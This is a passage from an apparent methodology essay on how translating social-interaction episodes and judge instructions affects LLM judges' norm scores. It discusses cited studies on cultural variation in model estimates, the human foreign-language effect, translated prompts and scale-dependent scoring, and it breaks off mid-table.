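In the Ohio office, an analyst tells her manager in a meeting, "Dave, that number's wrong." People there use first names and correct each other openly, so her social-rules score is 0. A Japanese rater may find the line abrupt, and it may well be abrupt in the rater's own office, but the score here should still be 0. The rater can apply the Ohio office's norms only if the Japanese text still shows that the meeting is in Ohio. If the translator replaces "Dave" with a family name and a job title, as GPT-4.5 did in Tenzer and colleagues' e-mails when given etiquette instructions, the rater loses a useful clue to the setting.

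Moving the episode to Osaka changes the city, the company and the names, which makes it a new episode, so both arguments allow a different score. But the writer has to decide what to hold constant. If the analyst still corrects her manager in front of everyone and calls him by his first name, the behaviour is the same and the norms differ. Her score might fall to −2, and if the judge is accurate, that fall would measure the difference in norms.

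The writer could instead have her use his title and raise the error after the meeting, as is usual in the new office. The score should then stay at 0. This version fairly tests an agent's manners in Osaka, but the equal scores wouldn't show that the two offices have the same norms, because the writer has already changed her behaviour to suit Osaka. If a benchmark relocates some episodes one way and some the other, nobody can interpret the average change in score.

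Suppose that in the Spanish text a young shop assistant addresses an older customer with the familiar *tú*. Strangers in Spain often do this, while the polite *usted* is more usual in Mexico, particularly towards older people. If the shop is in Madrid, a reader in Mexico City should score the assistant by the manners of Madrid. If the text doesn't say where the shop is, scores of 0 and −1 are both defensible, and the Spanish version has no single correct score. The audience argument is hard to apply here because the language doesn't determine which audience is meant.

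The bilingual family is Korean-American and lives in Chicago. The teenage son normally speaks Korean to his grandmother and English to his mother. During a quarrel at dinner, he answers his grandmother in English. Switching languages is itself an act, and it may hurt her more than his words. Translating the whole scene into either language removes that act, even though the dinner is still set in Chicago. So the setting argument needs an exception for episodes where the choice of language matters, and the translator should mark who speaks which language.

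Neither "Korean norms" nor "American norms" would fit this dinner well. The grandmother might expect deference in Korean but accept blunter speech in English, or she might find any English at her table disrespectful. The judge could learn which is true only from the background.

### A language is not a society

In three of the four cases, knowing the language of the text isn't enough to pick the right norms. Many societies share a language with others, many have more than one, and speakers of most large languages also live abroad. Norms also vary within a society. *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of singing loudly and dancing at a bazaar, which in Iran is normal for men but taboo for women.

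Their experiment varied the language and the society separately. They collected 1,699 Iranian norms, and three native Farsi speakers labelled each one as expected, normal or taboo. Six models then tried to predict the labels. The prompt either named Iran or didn't, and the norm was described in English or Farsi, but the instructions were always in English. The table gives weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for perfect labels, as a simple average over the six models.

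| | Iran not named | Iran named |
|---|---|---|
| Norm in English | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Norm in Farsi | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The models did slightly worse with the norm in Farsi than in English, so translating it was not a substitute for naming Iran. In English, naming Iran helped all six models, although one barely improved. In Farsi, nearly all of the average gain from naming Iran came from one small model, Aya, which started from a very low score. The other five changed by about 0.01 or less. The researchers collected the answers in October 2024, and newer models may well connect Farsi with Iran more reliably. That might not always be an improvement, because people outside Iran, such as a family in Toronto, also ask questions in Farsi.

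### How accurately models estimate local norms

Naming the society helps only if the judge can estimate that society's norms. The best recent test of this is *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026), which covers single behaviours rather than episodes. It compared four models with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Each scenario paired one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, flirting or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations, such as a party.

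The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating in a named society, five times for each society and scenario. To check whether the models made societies look too similar, they computed a ratio for each scenario, which they call compression:

$$C_s = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies}}{\text{standard deviation of the survey averages across societies}}$$

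A ratio of 1 means that the model's estimates vary as much between societies as the survey averages do. One correlation shows whether the model's estimates for a given scenario are higher for societies that find it more acceptable. A second shows whether its estimates for a given society are higher for the scenarios that society finds more acceptable.

| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios |
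|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models ranked scenarios within a society well, but they estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size and were poor at identifying which societies were stricter. A judge can therefore look competent in any one society by ranking behaviour in an order that holds nearly everywhere, yet still be unreliable about whether one society is stricter than another on a particular point.

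Within each society, the models' ratings varied more than the survey respondents' did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers doesn't explain the small differences. Correcting for sampling noise in the survey raised the compression ratio only to between 0.47 and 0.54.

Accuracy also depended strongly on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.16 for arguing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour that some find vulgar. They call this provisional because they had only 15 behaviours. The pattern is a problem for social benchmarks, because scenes such as a disagreement about a deadline involve arguing and talking.

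The errors tended to be smaller for more developed societies. Those societies also had more typical norms and used more of the scale, and these two features accounted for most, and sometimes all, of the advantage.

The survey is an imperfect standard. Its samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. Asking GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings hardly improved its correlation with them, so a mismatch in age or education probably isn't the main problem. The survey also used 41 translated questionnaires, so some of the measured difference between societies could come from how a question or scale was worded in one language, and we shouldn't expect a model to reproduce that part.

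### What local-language prompts add

If models learned about Japanese manners mainly from Japanese text, a Japanese prompt might bring out knowledge that an English one misses. Eriksson and colleagues tested this on 30 scenarios in 16 societies, including Japan, South Korea and Mexico. They asked about each society in the language of its survey and measured how much of the shortfall in variation disappeared:

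$$\text{Share removed} = \frac{C_{\text{local}} - C_{\text{English}}}{1 - C_{\text{English}}}$$

For GPT-5.4, for example, compression rose from 0.41 under English prompts to 0.72 under local-language prompts. This increase of 0.31 removed about 53% of the original 0.59 shortfall from 1.

| Model | Compression, English | Compression, local language | Share of shortfall removed | Correlation across societies, English to local |
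|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 23% | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 53% | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 69% | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 22% | 0.30 to 0.43 |

Local-language prompts thus removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, but the estimates became only modestly more accurate, with the average error falling by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale five points wide. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most variation between societies but improved the least in both correlation and error, so added variation evidently does not always make the estimates much more accurate.

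A level shift could produce this result. If a model gives generally higher ratings in Turkish and lower ones in German, asking about each country in its own language will make Turkey and Germany look more different, whatever their norms are. To check this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When all four questions are in Turkish, a level shift affects every country equally and cancels out of the comparison. The table shows how much compression rose over its value with English prompts.

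| Model | Each country in its own language | All four countries in one language (average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.22 | +0.09 |

For GPT-5.4, the whole increase depended on using a different language for each country. That could still reflect real knowledge if a Turkish prompt brings out facts about Turkey but not about Germany, but then the extra variation should match the survey. The match improved somewhat in GPT-5.4 and Gemini, though neither improvement was larger than its standard error, and it did not improve in the other two models. Four countries and 28 usable scenarios are too few to rule out a real gain, but the result is a good reason not to treat a larger difference between languages as cultural insight.

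The closest evidence on the Madrid and Mexico City case comes from Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where respondents had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so the wording can't explain any difference between their answers. Eriksson and colleagues compared the models' estimated differences between the two countries with the surveyed ones, using a slope that is 1 if the model recovers the differences in full and 0 if it recovers none. The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 with English prompts and from −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic ones. No model came close to recovering the surveyed differences, even though every prompt named the country. A judge reading a Spanish episode might do better with Spain and Mexico, but it would be unwise to assume so.

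### When no society is named

Many short scenarios have no stated location. The seller of the antique chair in SOTOPIA has a patio and prices the chair in dollars, which suggests the United States without establishing it. If a Japanese translator converts the price into yen, the scenario suggests Japan instead.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. Without a named society, the models seem to default to something like their own version of American norms. But when the researchers compared these default answers with actual survey ratings from the 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model.

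The prompts in other languages always named a society, so the study doesn't show whether the default changes with the language. A judge that reads an episode in Japanese that names no location might apply its idea of American manners, Japanese manners or a mixture. Any of these would be a guess, and readers couldn't tell from the score which one the judge had applied.

A sensible judge would first look for evidence of where the episode takes place, such as place names, currency, job titles and the characters' backgrounds. The language is also evidence, but it is weak evidence if the text has been translated, and the judge may not know that it has. Without other clues, the judge can still score behaviour that nearly every community would condemn, such as hitting a colleague. If someone uses a first name in a meeting, the judge should report that the score depends on where the meeting is.

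The judge could also score the episode several times, with a different society named each time. If the score varies a lot, the missing location clearly matters. If the score stays the same, the location may not matter, but models understate the differences between societies, so equal scores from one judge don't show that people in those societies would agree.

Benchmark developers can avoid most of this by stating the location in the background and keeping it in every translation. SOTOPIA has only 90 scenarios, so adding a sentence such as "The office is in Columbus, Ohio" to each would not take long. The judge might still misapply Ohio's norms, but a human rater could check the score against a definite standard.

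### Whether judgments that vary by language match local norms

Different judgments in different languages do not necessarily show that a model has adopted the norms of each community. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues put nine moral dilemmas to three older models in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) and found that the verdicts varied by language. They speculated that this might reflect the values of the societies that speak those languages, but they also proposed other explanations.

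In their results, the English and Russian verdicts were the furthest apart for GPT-4 and Llama 2 but quite similar for ChatGPT. This is a reason to doubt that the difference came from Russian values, since one would then expect it to show up in all three models.

A better test compares the models' judgments with those of local people. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on moral judgments in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three of their four benchmarks were translations, but the fourth, UniMoral, has dilemmas in all six languages, with judgments from native annotators in each. The table shows how well the models matched the annotators' majority view in each language.

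| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted F1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The model agreed with Hindi-speaking annotators in Hindi far less often than it agreed with English-speaking annotators in English. If reading Hindi led a model to adopt the norms of Hindi speakers, the two rates should be about the same. Chinese also did not score highest on a set of Chinese dilemmas labelled by Chinese annotators. Russian translations did, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

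These scores don't isolate knowledge of norms, because a model that understands Hindi poorly would also score badly. Each language also had different annotators, who may have agreed with one another less in some languages than in others. But neither possibility supports the claim that changing the language gives a model local norms.

Farid and colleagues also examined how one of the models, Qwen-3.5-27B, explained its decisions. It argued mostly from consequences in five languages, but used more arguments from duty in Hindi, which the researchers call broadly consistent with earlier work on South Asian moral thinking. An explanation in Hindi may therefore sound local, but that would be weak evidence that local people share its verdict, because Hindi agreement across the models was 0.32.

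The researchers also tested whether the human annotators' moral values predicted the models' choices. Concern about care and harm, which many psychologists regard as widely shared, was not a significant predictor in any language. No value was a significant predictor in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Concern for fairness had opposite effects in English and Spanish. A missing association can result from too little data, so this analysis is weaker than the comparison with the annotators' judgments.

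The study used moral dilemmas rather than social episodes, tested the choice of the right action rather than the scoring of manners, and included no proprietary models. It still makes cultural adaptation a poor default explanation for a changed score. A judge that is harsher in Hindi may have applied a Hindi-speaking community's norms, misunderstood the text or used the scale differently, and the harsher score alone doesn't show which.

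### The foreign-language effect in people

People's moral choices also depend on language. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) tested people in either their native language or a foreign one, using the footbridge dilemma. In this dilemma, a runaway train threatens five people, and pushing a heavy man from a bridge onto the track would save them but kill him. In the first experiment, with 317 participants, 20% of those using their native language said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those using a foreign one. In the second, with 725 participants, the figures were 18% and 44%.

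This could be cultural, perhaps because reading in Spanish reminds people of norms from Spanish-speaking societies. Costa and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by including both native English speakers and native Spanish speakers.

| Share who would push the man | Dilemma in English | Dilemma in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers of English | 18% | 40% |
| Native speakers of Spanish | 47% | 19% |

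The two groups shifted in opposite directions when they read Spanish. If the shift came from norms tied to Spanish, both groups should have moved the same way. The plain average of the two groups is about 33% in English and 30% in Spanish, so the shift depended on whether the language was foreign to the reader.

Random answers from confused readers don't explain the result either. In a milder dilemma, where one only has to pull a switch to divert the train, about 80% chose to save the five in both the native and the foreign language. Confusion should have pushed the foreign-language figure down towards 50%.

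Later reviews found a smaller effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined 19 papers with 9,672 participants. The effect, measured as the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.23 overall and 0.32 for dilemmas that involve direct personal harm. For judgments of everyday moral situations, which are closest to a social episode, it was 0.12 and not reliably different from zero. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis in which even the effect for personal dilemmas was very small.

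Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making depends on language*, pooled 91 experiments on moral dilemmas and risky choices and found an odds ratio of 1.34. If 20% of people would push the man in their native language, this ratio implies about 25% in a foreign one. The results varied so much, however, that the range they expect for a similar new study runs from 0.29 to 6.11, or from about 7% to 60% in the same example. (Their table of data lists the counts from Costa and colleagues with the two choices swapped. If that error also went into the calculation, the pooled effect is somewhat too small.)

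The reviews disagree about whether fluency weakens the effect. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found that more proficient speakers less often chose to sacrifice one person. Del Maschio and colleagues found that proficiency had no influence. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) also found no influence of proficiency, but found that the similarity of the two languages mattered.

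Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found that a foreign language weakened emotions in both the footbridge and switch dilemmas but changed judgments only in the footbridge dilemma, so weaker emotions didn't account for the change. In further scenarios, language affected judgments when the action broke a social or moral norm. They propose that people have less access to their knowledge of norms in a foreign language, perhaps because they learned most norms in their native language.

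Under this second explanation, a Korean who is less troubled by rudeness when she reads about it in English is applying the same norm, not a more relaxed English one, but recalls it less readily. The explanation therefore doesn't support different scores for different languages, even though it involves norms directly.

The effect also appears with regional languages. Del Maschio and colleagues describe an experiment in which proficient speakers of Italian and Venetian, a regional language of Italy, made different decisions in the two languages, even though both stirred similar emotions. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (2024) likewise reports that regional languages make people less inclined to follow moral rules. Speakers of Venetian and Italian in the same town live in the same society, so different local norms can't easily explain a difference between their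 answers in the two languages.

### Bilingual people's answers to surveys

In surveys, the effect of language looks more cultural. For *Language and the Bicultural Self* (2002), Ross, Xun and Wilson had Chinese-born students in Canada describe themselves and answer questions in either Chinese or English. Those who used Chinese agreed more with Chinese cultural views and described themselves more often as members of groups. In *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* (2005), Harzing found that students in different countries gave more similar answers in English than in their own languages. The models in Eriksson and colleagues' study similarly showed smaller differences between societies when prompted in English, though the cause may be different.

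These results lend some support to the audience argument, because they fit the idea that a language brings a particular audience or set of experiences to mind. They don't show that the norm differs, because the Chinese-born students all lived in the same country and received a questionnaire language at random. A student might have answered differently in Chinese because she pictured a Chinese reader, because the Chinese wording meant something slightly different, or because people who answer in Chinese use the ends of a scale less. She might also have remembered different events, since Del Maschio and colleagues note that memories carry a trace of the language in which people formed them.

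Even if the language brought different norms to the student's mind, it wouldn't change which norms apply to an episode. In the Chicago family, the son may think of his grandmother's rules when he reads in Korean and of his school's rules when he reads in English. If he scores a quarrel from an Ohio office more severely in Korean translation, that doesn't show that the office has stricter rules. His mother's scores might not change in the same way. *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* (2018) reports that language dominance influences how people who learned two languages early respond to moral dilemmas, and members of one family can have different dominant languages.

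This matters for any study that uses bilingual raters to check a judge. Suppose a Korean rater with good English reads the Seoul dinner in both languages and gives the junior −4 in Korean and −1 in English. Her scores match the judge's, but they don't confirm that the judge is right about two cultures, because both versions take place in Seoul and the same local norms apply. The English text may not convey the dropped verb endings, or the rudeness may trouble her less in a foreign language. To find out what the norms are, a researcher would have to ask people who work in Seoul, in Korean, how a junior should speak to a senior at such a dinner, and ask people in Ohio, in English, the corresponding question about their own office.

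## Translating the judge's instructions

Suppose that a judge reads the Seoul dinner in Korean twice, first with English instructions and then with Korean ones. The junior drops the same verb endings both times. If the social-rules score falls from −2 to −4, and repeated readings rule out noise, the new instructions must have changed what the judge looks for or how it uses the scale, because the dialogue and the manners of the office stayed the same. This comparison requires holding the episode fixed, whereas the prompted judges of Zhou and colleagues read both the answers and the instructions in the new language.

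A translation error in the instructions also does more damage than one in an episode. A badly translated line changes the score of one episode, but a badly chosen word in the instructions can change the score of every episode. Let σ be the standard deviation of the difference in score for a single episode, and τ the standard deviation of the average score between equally competent translations of the instructions. With N episodes and K translations of the instructions, the standard error of the average difference is roughly

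$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{\tau^2}{K}}$$

If σ is 1.4, as in the earlier example of repeat noise, and τ is 0.3, an invented value, the standard error with 100 episodes and one Korean translation is about 0.33. Scoring 10,000 episodes lowers it only to 0.30, but using four translations with the original 100 episodes lowers it to about 0.2.

### Evaluative words and scale labels

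Instructions for scoring manners depend on words such as "rude", "appropriate" and "norm", which rarely have exact equivalents in other languages. The table gives two possible Korean translations for some of these words, and the last column roughly describes how the translations differ.

| English | Korean | What the Korean word suggests |
|---|---|---|
| moral (rules) | *dodeok* | Right and wrong, such as lying or cheating |
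| | *yejeol* | Etiquette, including how to address a senior |
| norm | *gyubeom* | A standard that people ought to follow |
| | *gwanseup* | A custom that people usually follow |
| rude | *muryehada* | Discourteous to anyone |
| | *beoreut-eopda* | Ill-mannered, usually of a younger person towards an older one |
| appropriate | *jeokjeolhada* | Suitable for the situation |
| | *baramjikhada* | Desirable, which is more than acceptable |

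SOTOPIA's instructions ask about "moral rules". If the Korean version uses *dodeok* (morality), the judge may not deduct points for the junior's dropped polite endings, because the junior neither lied nor cheated. If it uses *yejeol* (etiquette), the endings become the main offence. The score is meant to cover both, so either word alone is too narrow. Writing out the definition in Korean, including whether forms of address count, is better than looking for a single word that matches "moral".

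Scale labels can change in strength as well. In the version of SOTOPIA's instructions that describes each range in words, a relationship score of −5 to −3 means a significant decline. A Korean translator could render "significant" as *sangdanghan* ("considerable") or *simgakhan* ("serious"). An awkward dinner may cause a considerable decline in a working relationship but not a serious one, so the stronger word could move the score from −3 to −2 even though the judge's view of the dinner is the same.

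No study seems to have translated such words or labels while keeping everything else fixed. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) come closest in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, where they tested evaluative words within single languages. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models to questions about short moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. They asked about each story using several pairs of words, such as "wrong" and "right" or "oppose" and "support".

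When a model had to choose between two written statements, its story scores under two different pairs of words had a median correlation of 0.82. Scores from different models using the same words had a median correlation of 0.72. The choice of words therefore affected which stories the models condemned, but less than the choice of model did. These correlations don't show whether changing the words raised or lowered scores overall, and "wrong" and "oppose" are probably easier to match across languages than "rude". The stories were also single vignettes, not conversations.

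Huang and colleagues wrote their questions separately in each language instead of translating them. This avoids phrases that only make sense as translations, but the writers still have to agree on what they are asking.

### Translated instructions in 27 languages

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested translated instructions on a much larger scale. They had four open models (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) score texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5, using nine kinds of prompt, and collected over a million scores. The texts were translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to maths problems, not social episodes with several turns. Most were human-written reference texts, which should score well.

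The plain prompt gave the instructions in English whatever the language of the text. Another version gave the instructions, criteria and score definitions in the language of the text. The table shows how much the average score changed when the translated instructions replaced the English ones. The means cover 19 languages, excluding English and the languages that appeared in only one type of task.

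| Language | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| French | +0.20 | +1.24 | −0.68 | −0.74 |
| Catalan | −0.06 | +1.82 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Hausa | −1.56 | +1.19 | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Mean of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

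On the same texts, translating the instructions raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 and lowered Aya's by 0.32. In Spanish, Gemma's scores rose by nearly two points while those of the smaller Qwen fell by almost one, so no single correction for Spanish instructions could work for both.

Gemma's increase probably has more to do with its low English baseline than with language. With the plain English prompt, Gemma's scores averaged only 2.29 for question answering, although people had written the answers and average scores on that task were generally above 4.5. Its averages were 3.15 for summaries and 2.90 for maths. With the other kinds of prompt, most of which were also in English, its scores were in the same range as those of the other judges. Something about the plain prompt evidently made Gemma too harsh, and almost any change to it helped. Gemma's scores also had more room to rise than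 those of a judge that already gives nearly 5.

Aya's average is also misleading, because Persian, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba account for the whole decrease. The changes in the other 15 languages average zero. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that Aya's multilingual training taught it to process text in a way that translated prompts disrupt. That doesn't explain why Spanish and French instructions slightly raised its scores.

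Bad translations of the instructions may explain part of the decrease, because native speakers checked the French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian versions but not the Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba ones. Even so, Aya's scores fell by 1.19 in Persian, and the effects on both Qwen models were largest in languages with checked instructions.

The Catalan translation was verified, but it doesn't match the English prompt exactly. The English prompt calls the judge an evaluator, while the printed Catalan version calls it an expert. The Catalan version also adds that 1 means "very bad" and 5 means "excellent", and it leaves out the request to score each criterion before giving an overall score. Any of these changes could affect a judge's scores even if the language stayed the same. To isolate the effect of language, a researcher would need an English prompt with the same changes.

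Across all nine kinds of prompt, the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the kind of prompt 1.2%, and the particular combination of judge and prompt 5.6%. A prompt's success with one judge is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another. All four judges are fairly old by 2026 standards, and newer models may follow translated instructions more consistently.

### Keeping the instructions in English

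Many researchers leave the judge's instructions in English. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual reasons, which are consistency and avoiding bad translations. These are good reasons, but English instructions aren't neutral. For example, they may apply the English word "rude" to a Korean conversation, and the judge still has to decide what counts as rude in Korea.

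Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, found that English instructions worked better than translated ones for Spanish and Basque. They trained models to score answers from 1 to 5 and compared two versions of the material. One was fully translated, including the scoring criteria, while the other had only the task and the answer in Spanish or Basque. Judges trained with English criteria reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material. Judges also did better when the criteria were in English during scoring.

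But the design may favour English. GPT-4o wrote the test set's answers to match particular scores under English criteria, so the reference scores depend on the English wording. The partly translated version also kept the model answer in English, which alone may have helped the judges. The test set contained only single answers to instructions, where correctness and completeness matter more than manners.

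Mehrabi and colleagues' results are in the opposite direction for three of their four judges. The table gives the rank correlations between the judges' scores and human ratings of translations into African languages.

| Prompt | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions that name the language | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Translated instructions | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
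| Translate the text into English, then judge | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

With translated instructions, scores from Gemma and both Qwen models agreed slightly better with people's scores, while Aya's agreed much less. The gains are only 0.02 to 0.05, so they hardly show that translating the instructions is worth the effort. But they show that English instructions aren't always better, even in languages where one would expect a model to understand translated instructions poorly.

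The English prompt in the first row tells the judge to use "the same criteria applied to English content". That instruction is sensible for checking whether a summary is accurate, but a social benchmark should not copy it. For the Seoul dinner, it could lead the judge to ignore the verb endings, because English conversations don't have them. English instructions for the dinner should name Seoul as the setting and tell the judge that speech levels count.

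### Translating the episode before judging it

A researcher can also translate the text into English and have the judge score the English version. The judge then reads everything in English, which is probably the language it handles best. In their version, Mehrabi and colleagues use one prompt to have the judge "mentally translate" the text, write down its understanding in English, and then score that.

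This method had the lowest agreement with people for three of the four judges in the table above, and the lowest on average over three sets of human ratings (0.321). Part of the reason may be that the judges were scoring the fluency and terminology of a translation, and an English paraphrase of a Swahili sentence doesn't show whether the Swahili is fluent.

Honorifics cause the same difficulty. If a separate program translates the dinner into English first, the verb endings don't reach the judge, and the score will probably be close to the −1 of the English episode. With Mehrabi and colleagues' single prompt, the judge still receives the Korean text and could write that the junior has switched to casual speech. But the prompt requires only an English understanding, and a model may well leave out a feature that doesn't affect the facts.

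Translating first can also make scores look more reliable than they are. Mehrabi and colleagues measured how much average scores varied between languages by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. Across translation and summary tasks, this figure was 0.103 with translation first, 0.135 with the plain English prompt and 0.162 with translated instructions. Translating first therefore gave the most consistent scores across languages, even though it agreed least with people. Removing the honorifics from every Korean and Japanese episode would have a similar result, because honorifics are one of the things that could make the scores differ.

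Two other studies show what can be lost in this step, though neither used conversations between characters. *PerCul* (2025) tested whether models understood the culture in Persian stories, then repeated the test with English translations by GPT-4o. Among the questions that a model answered correctly in Persian but wrongly in English, nearly 19% had a correct translation that lost a cultural nuance. For example, respecting bread has a significance in Persian culture that the English words don't convey. About 27% had translation errors caused by the lack of an equivalent. In the remaining 54%, the translation was accurate and the model still answered wrongly.

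*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared a judge's scores for models' replies in the original language with its scores for English translations of the same replies. The scores were similar for most languages with plenty of training data. Where they differed, the judge mainly rated the English versions as supporting limits on rights more strongly, and more of the scores were extreme. The researchers suspect that translation from less common languages loses information. Hedges and qualifications could easily be lost, which would make a speaker in an argument between colleagues seem blunter.

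Notes or speech-level labels could restore some of what this step removes, but a researcher who has such labels might as well give them to the judge with the Korean text.

### Number habits

Even instructions with perfectly matched wording can produce different scores, because models are more likely to give some numbers than others. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026; the first author is not the Kim of the film-script study) changed only the range of the scale and kept the answers and criteria the same. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. It seems to have defaulted to a round number near the top without adjusting to the actual limit of 7.2.

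To compare 13 scales, the researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 100:

$$S_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

On the −5 to 5 scale, which SOTOPIA also uses for its relationship score, a 2 converts to 70 and a 0 converts to 50, so ten converted points equal one point on this scale. The researchers counted the answers whose converted scores changed by more than ten points when the judge used this scale instead of 0 to 5. The table gives the results for English answers with instructions in four languages.

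| Language of the instructions | Maths | Code | Chat | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.2% | 9.7% | 5.0% | 21.4% |
| Korean | 7.6% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 29.0% |
| Chinese | 1.4% | 9.9% | 6.4% | 26.0% |
| Japanese | 1.2% | 11.0% | 6.0% | 25.6% |

Changing the scale moved more scores with Korean instructions than with English ones in all four tasks. With Chinese and Japanese instructions, it moved fewer scores than with English ones in maths and more in the other three tasks. The differences are modest except in the last column. Kim and colleagues do not report repeating the scoring on an unchanged scale, so part of each figure may be random variation between runs.

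These percentages come from comparing scores with those on the 0 to 5 scale in the same language, so they don't measure how far scores rise or fall between languages. Suppose an answer gets 80 converted points on both scales with English instructions and 60 on both with Korean ones. The Korean score is 20 points lower, but the two scales give the same score within each language, so the answer doesn't count as a disagreement in either. A judge could also have the same average score in both languages even if its scores depend more on the scale in one of them.

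The same experiment contains better evidence that the judge's use of numbers varies with the language of the instructions. On a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, the judge gave the highest possible score to 33.9% of the English answers when the instructions were in English, 21.9% when they were in Korean, 14.3% in Chinese and 38.7% in Japanese. The answers were the same each time, and the prompts specified the same qualities in each language. However, a benchmark would not use such a scale, and a judge is probably more consistent on a scale with ordinary numbers.

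The tasks were also very different from social episodes. The judge scored single answers to maths problems, programming exercises and user requests, and gave one number without an explanation. Many of the answers were good enough for the maximum score, whereas relationship scores in SOTOPIA average around 2 to 3.6, so a judge there more often has to choose between numbers in the middle of the scale. Tasks that depended more on the judge's opinion were generally more sensitive to the scale, which suggests relationship scores could be too, but the study doesn't test this.

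Social rules is scored on a less familiar scale, from −10 to 0, which was not among the 13. The best score is 0, which is the worst score on most scales that start at 0. If a translation describes the score as a "rating of politeness", a judge might treat 0 as a bad mark, whereas "points deducted for violations" would make it clear that 0 is the best score.

Kim and colleagues found that telling the judge what the highest and lowest scores mean can reduce large shifts in scores. With English instructions and the 0.74 to 1.48 scale, 28.8% of chat scores moved by more than ten points. The share fell to 14.1% when the prompt also told the judge to give 1.48 to a perfect answer and 0.74 to a completely wrong one. For social rules, the instructions in every language should say that 0 means no violation and give an example of a small deduction.

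Changing the scale affected the agents' scores more than their ranking. In one comparison, GPT-5-mini ranked eight models in the same order on all six scales, although two of the scales lowered the average chat score by more than nine points. But those models were easy to separate. Their chat averages on the 0 to 5 scale ranged from 42.3 to 96.4 after conversion, while competing agents in SOTOPIA can differ by a few hundredths of a point.

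### What "yes" means after a negative question

Some judges answer yes-or-no questions instead of choosing a number, as in the checklists that Haznitrama and Oh used for translated subtitles. A program may then read only the first word and count every "yes" as a violation. This can miscount answers when the question is negative, because languages differ in how they answer such questions.

In English, answering "yes" to "Wasn't that wrong?" normally means that it was wrong. A neutral Japanese version is *Sore wa machigatte inakatta n desu ka?* Answering *hai* ("yes") to this conventionally confirms the negative statement, so it means that the act wasn't wrong. The table compares what the speaker means with what a program records if it treats every "yes" as "wrong".

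| Language | First word | What the speaker means | What the program records |
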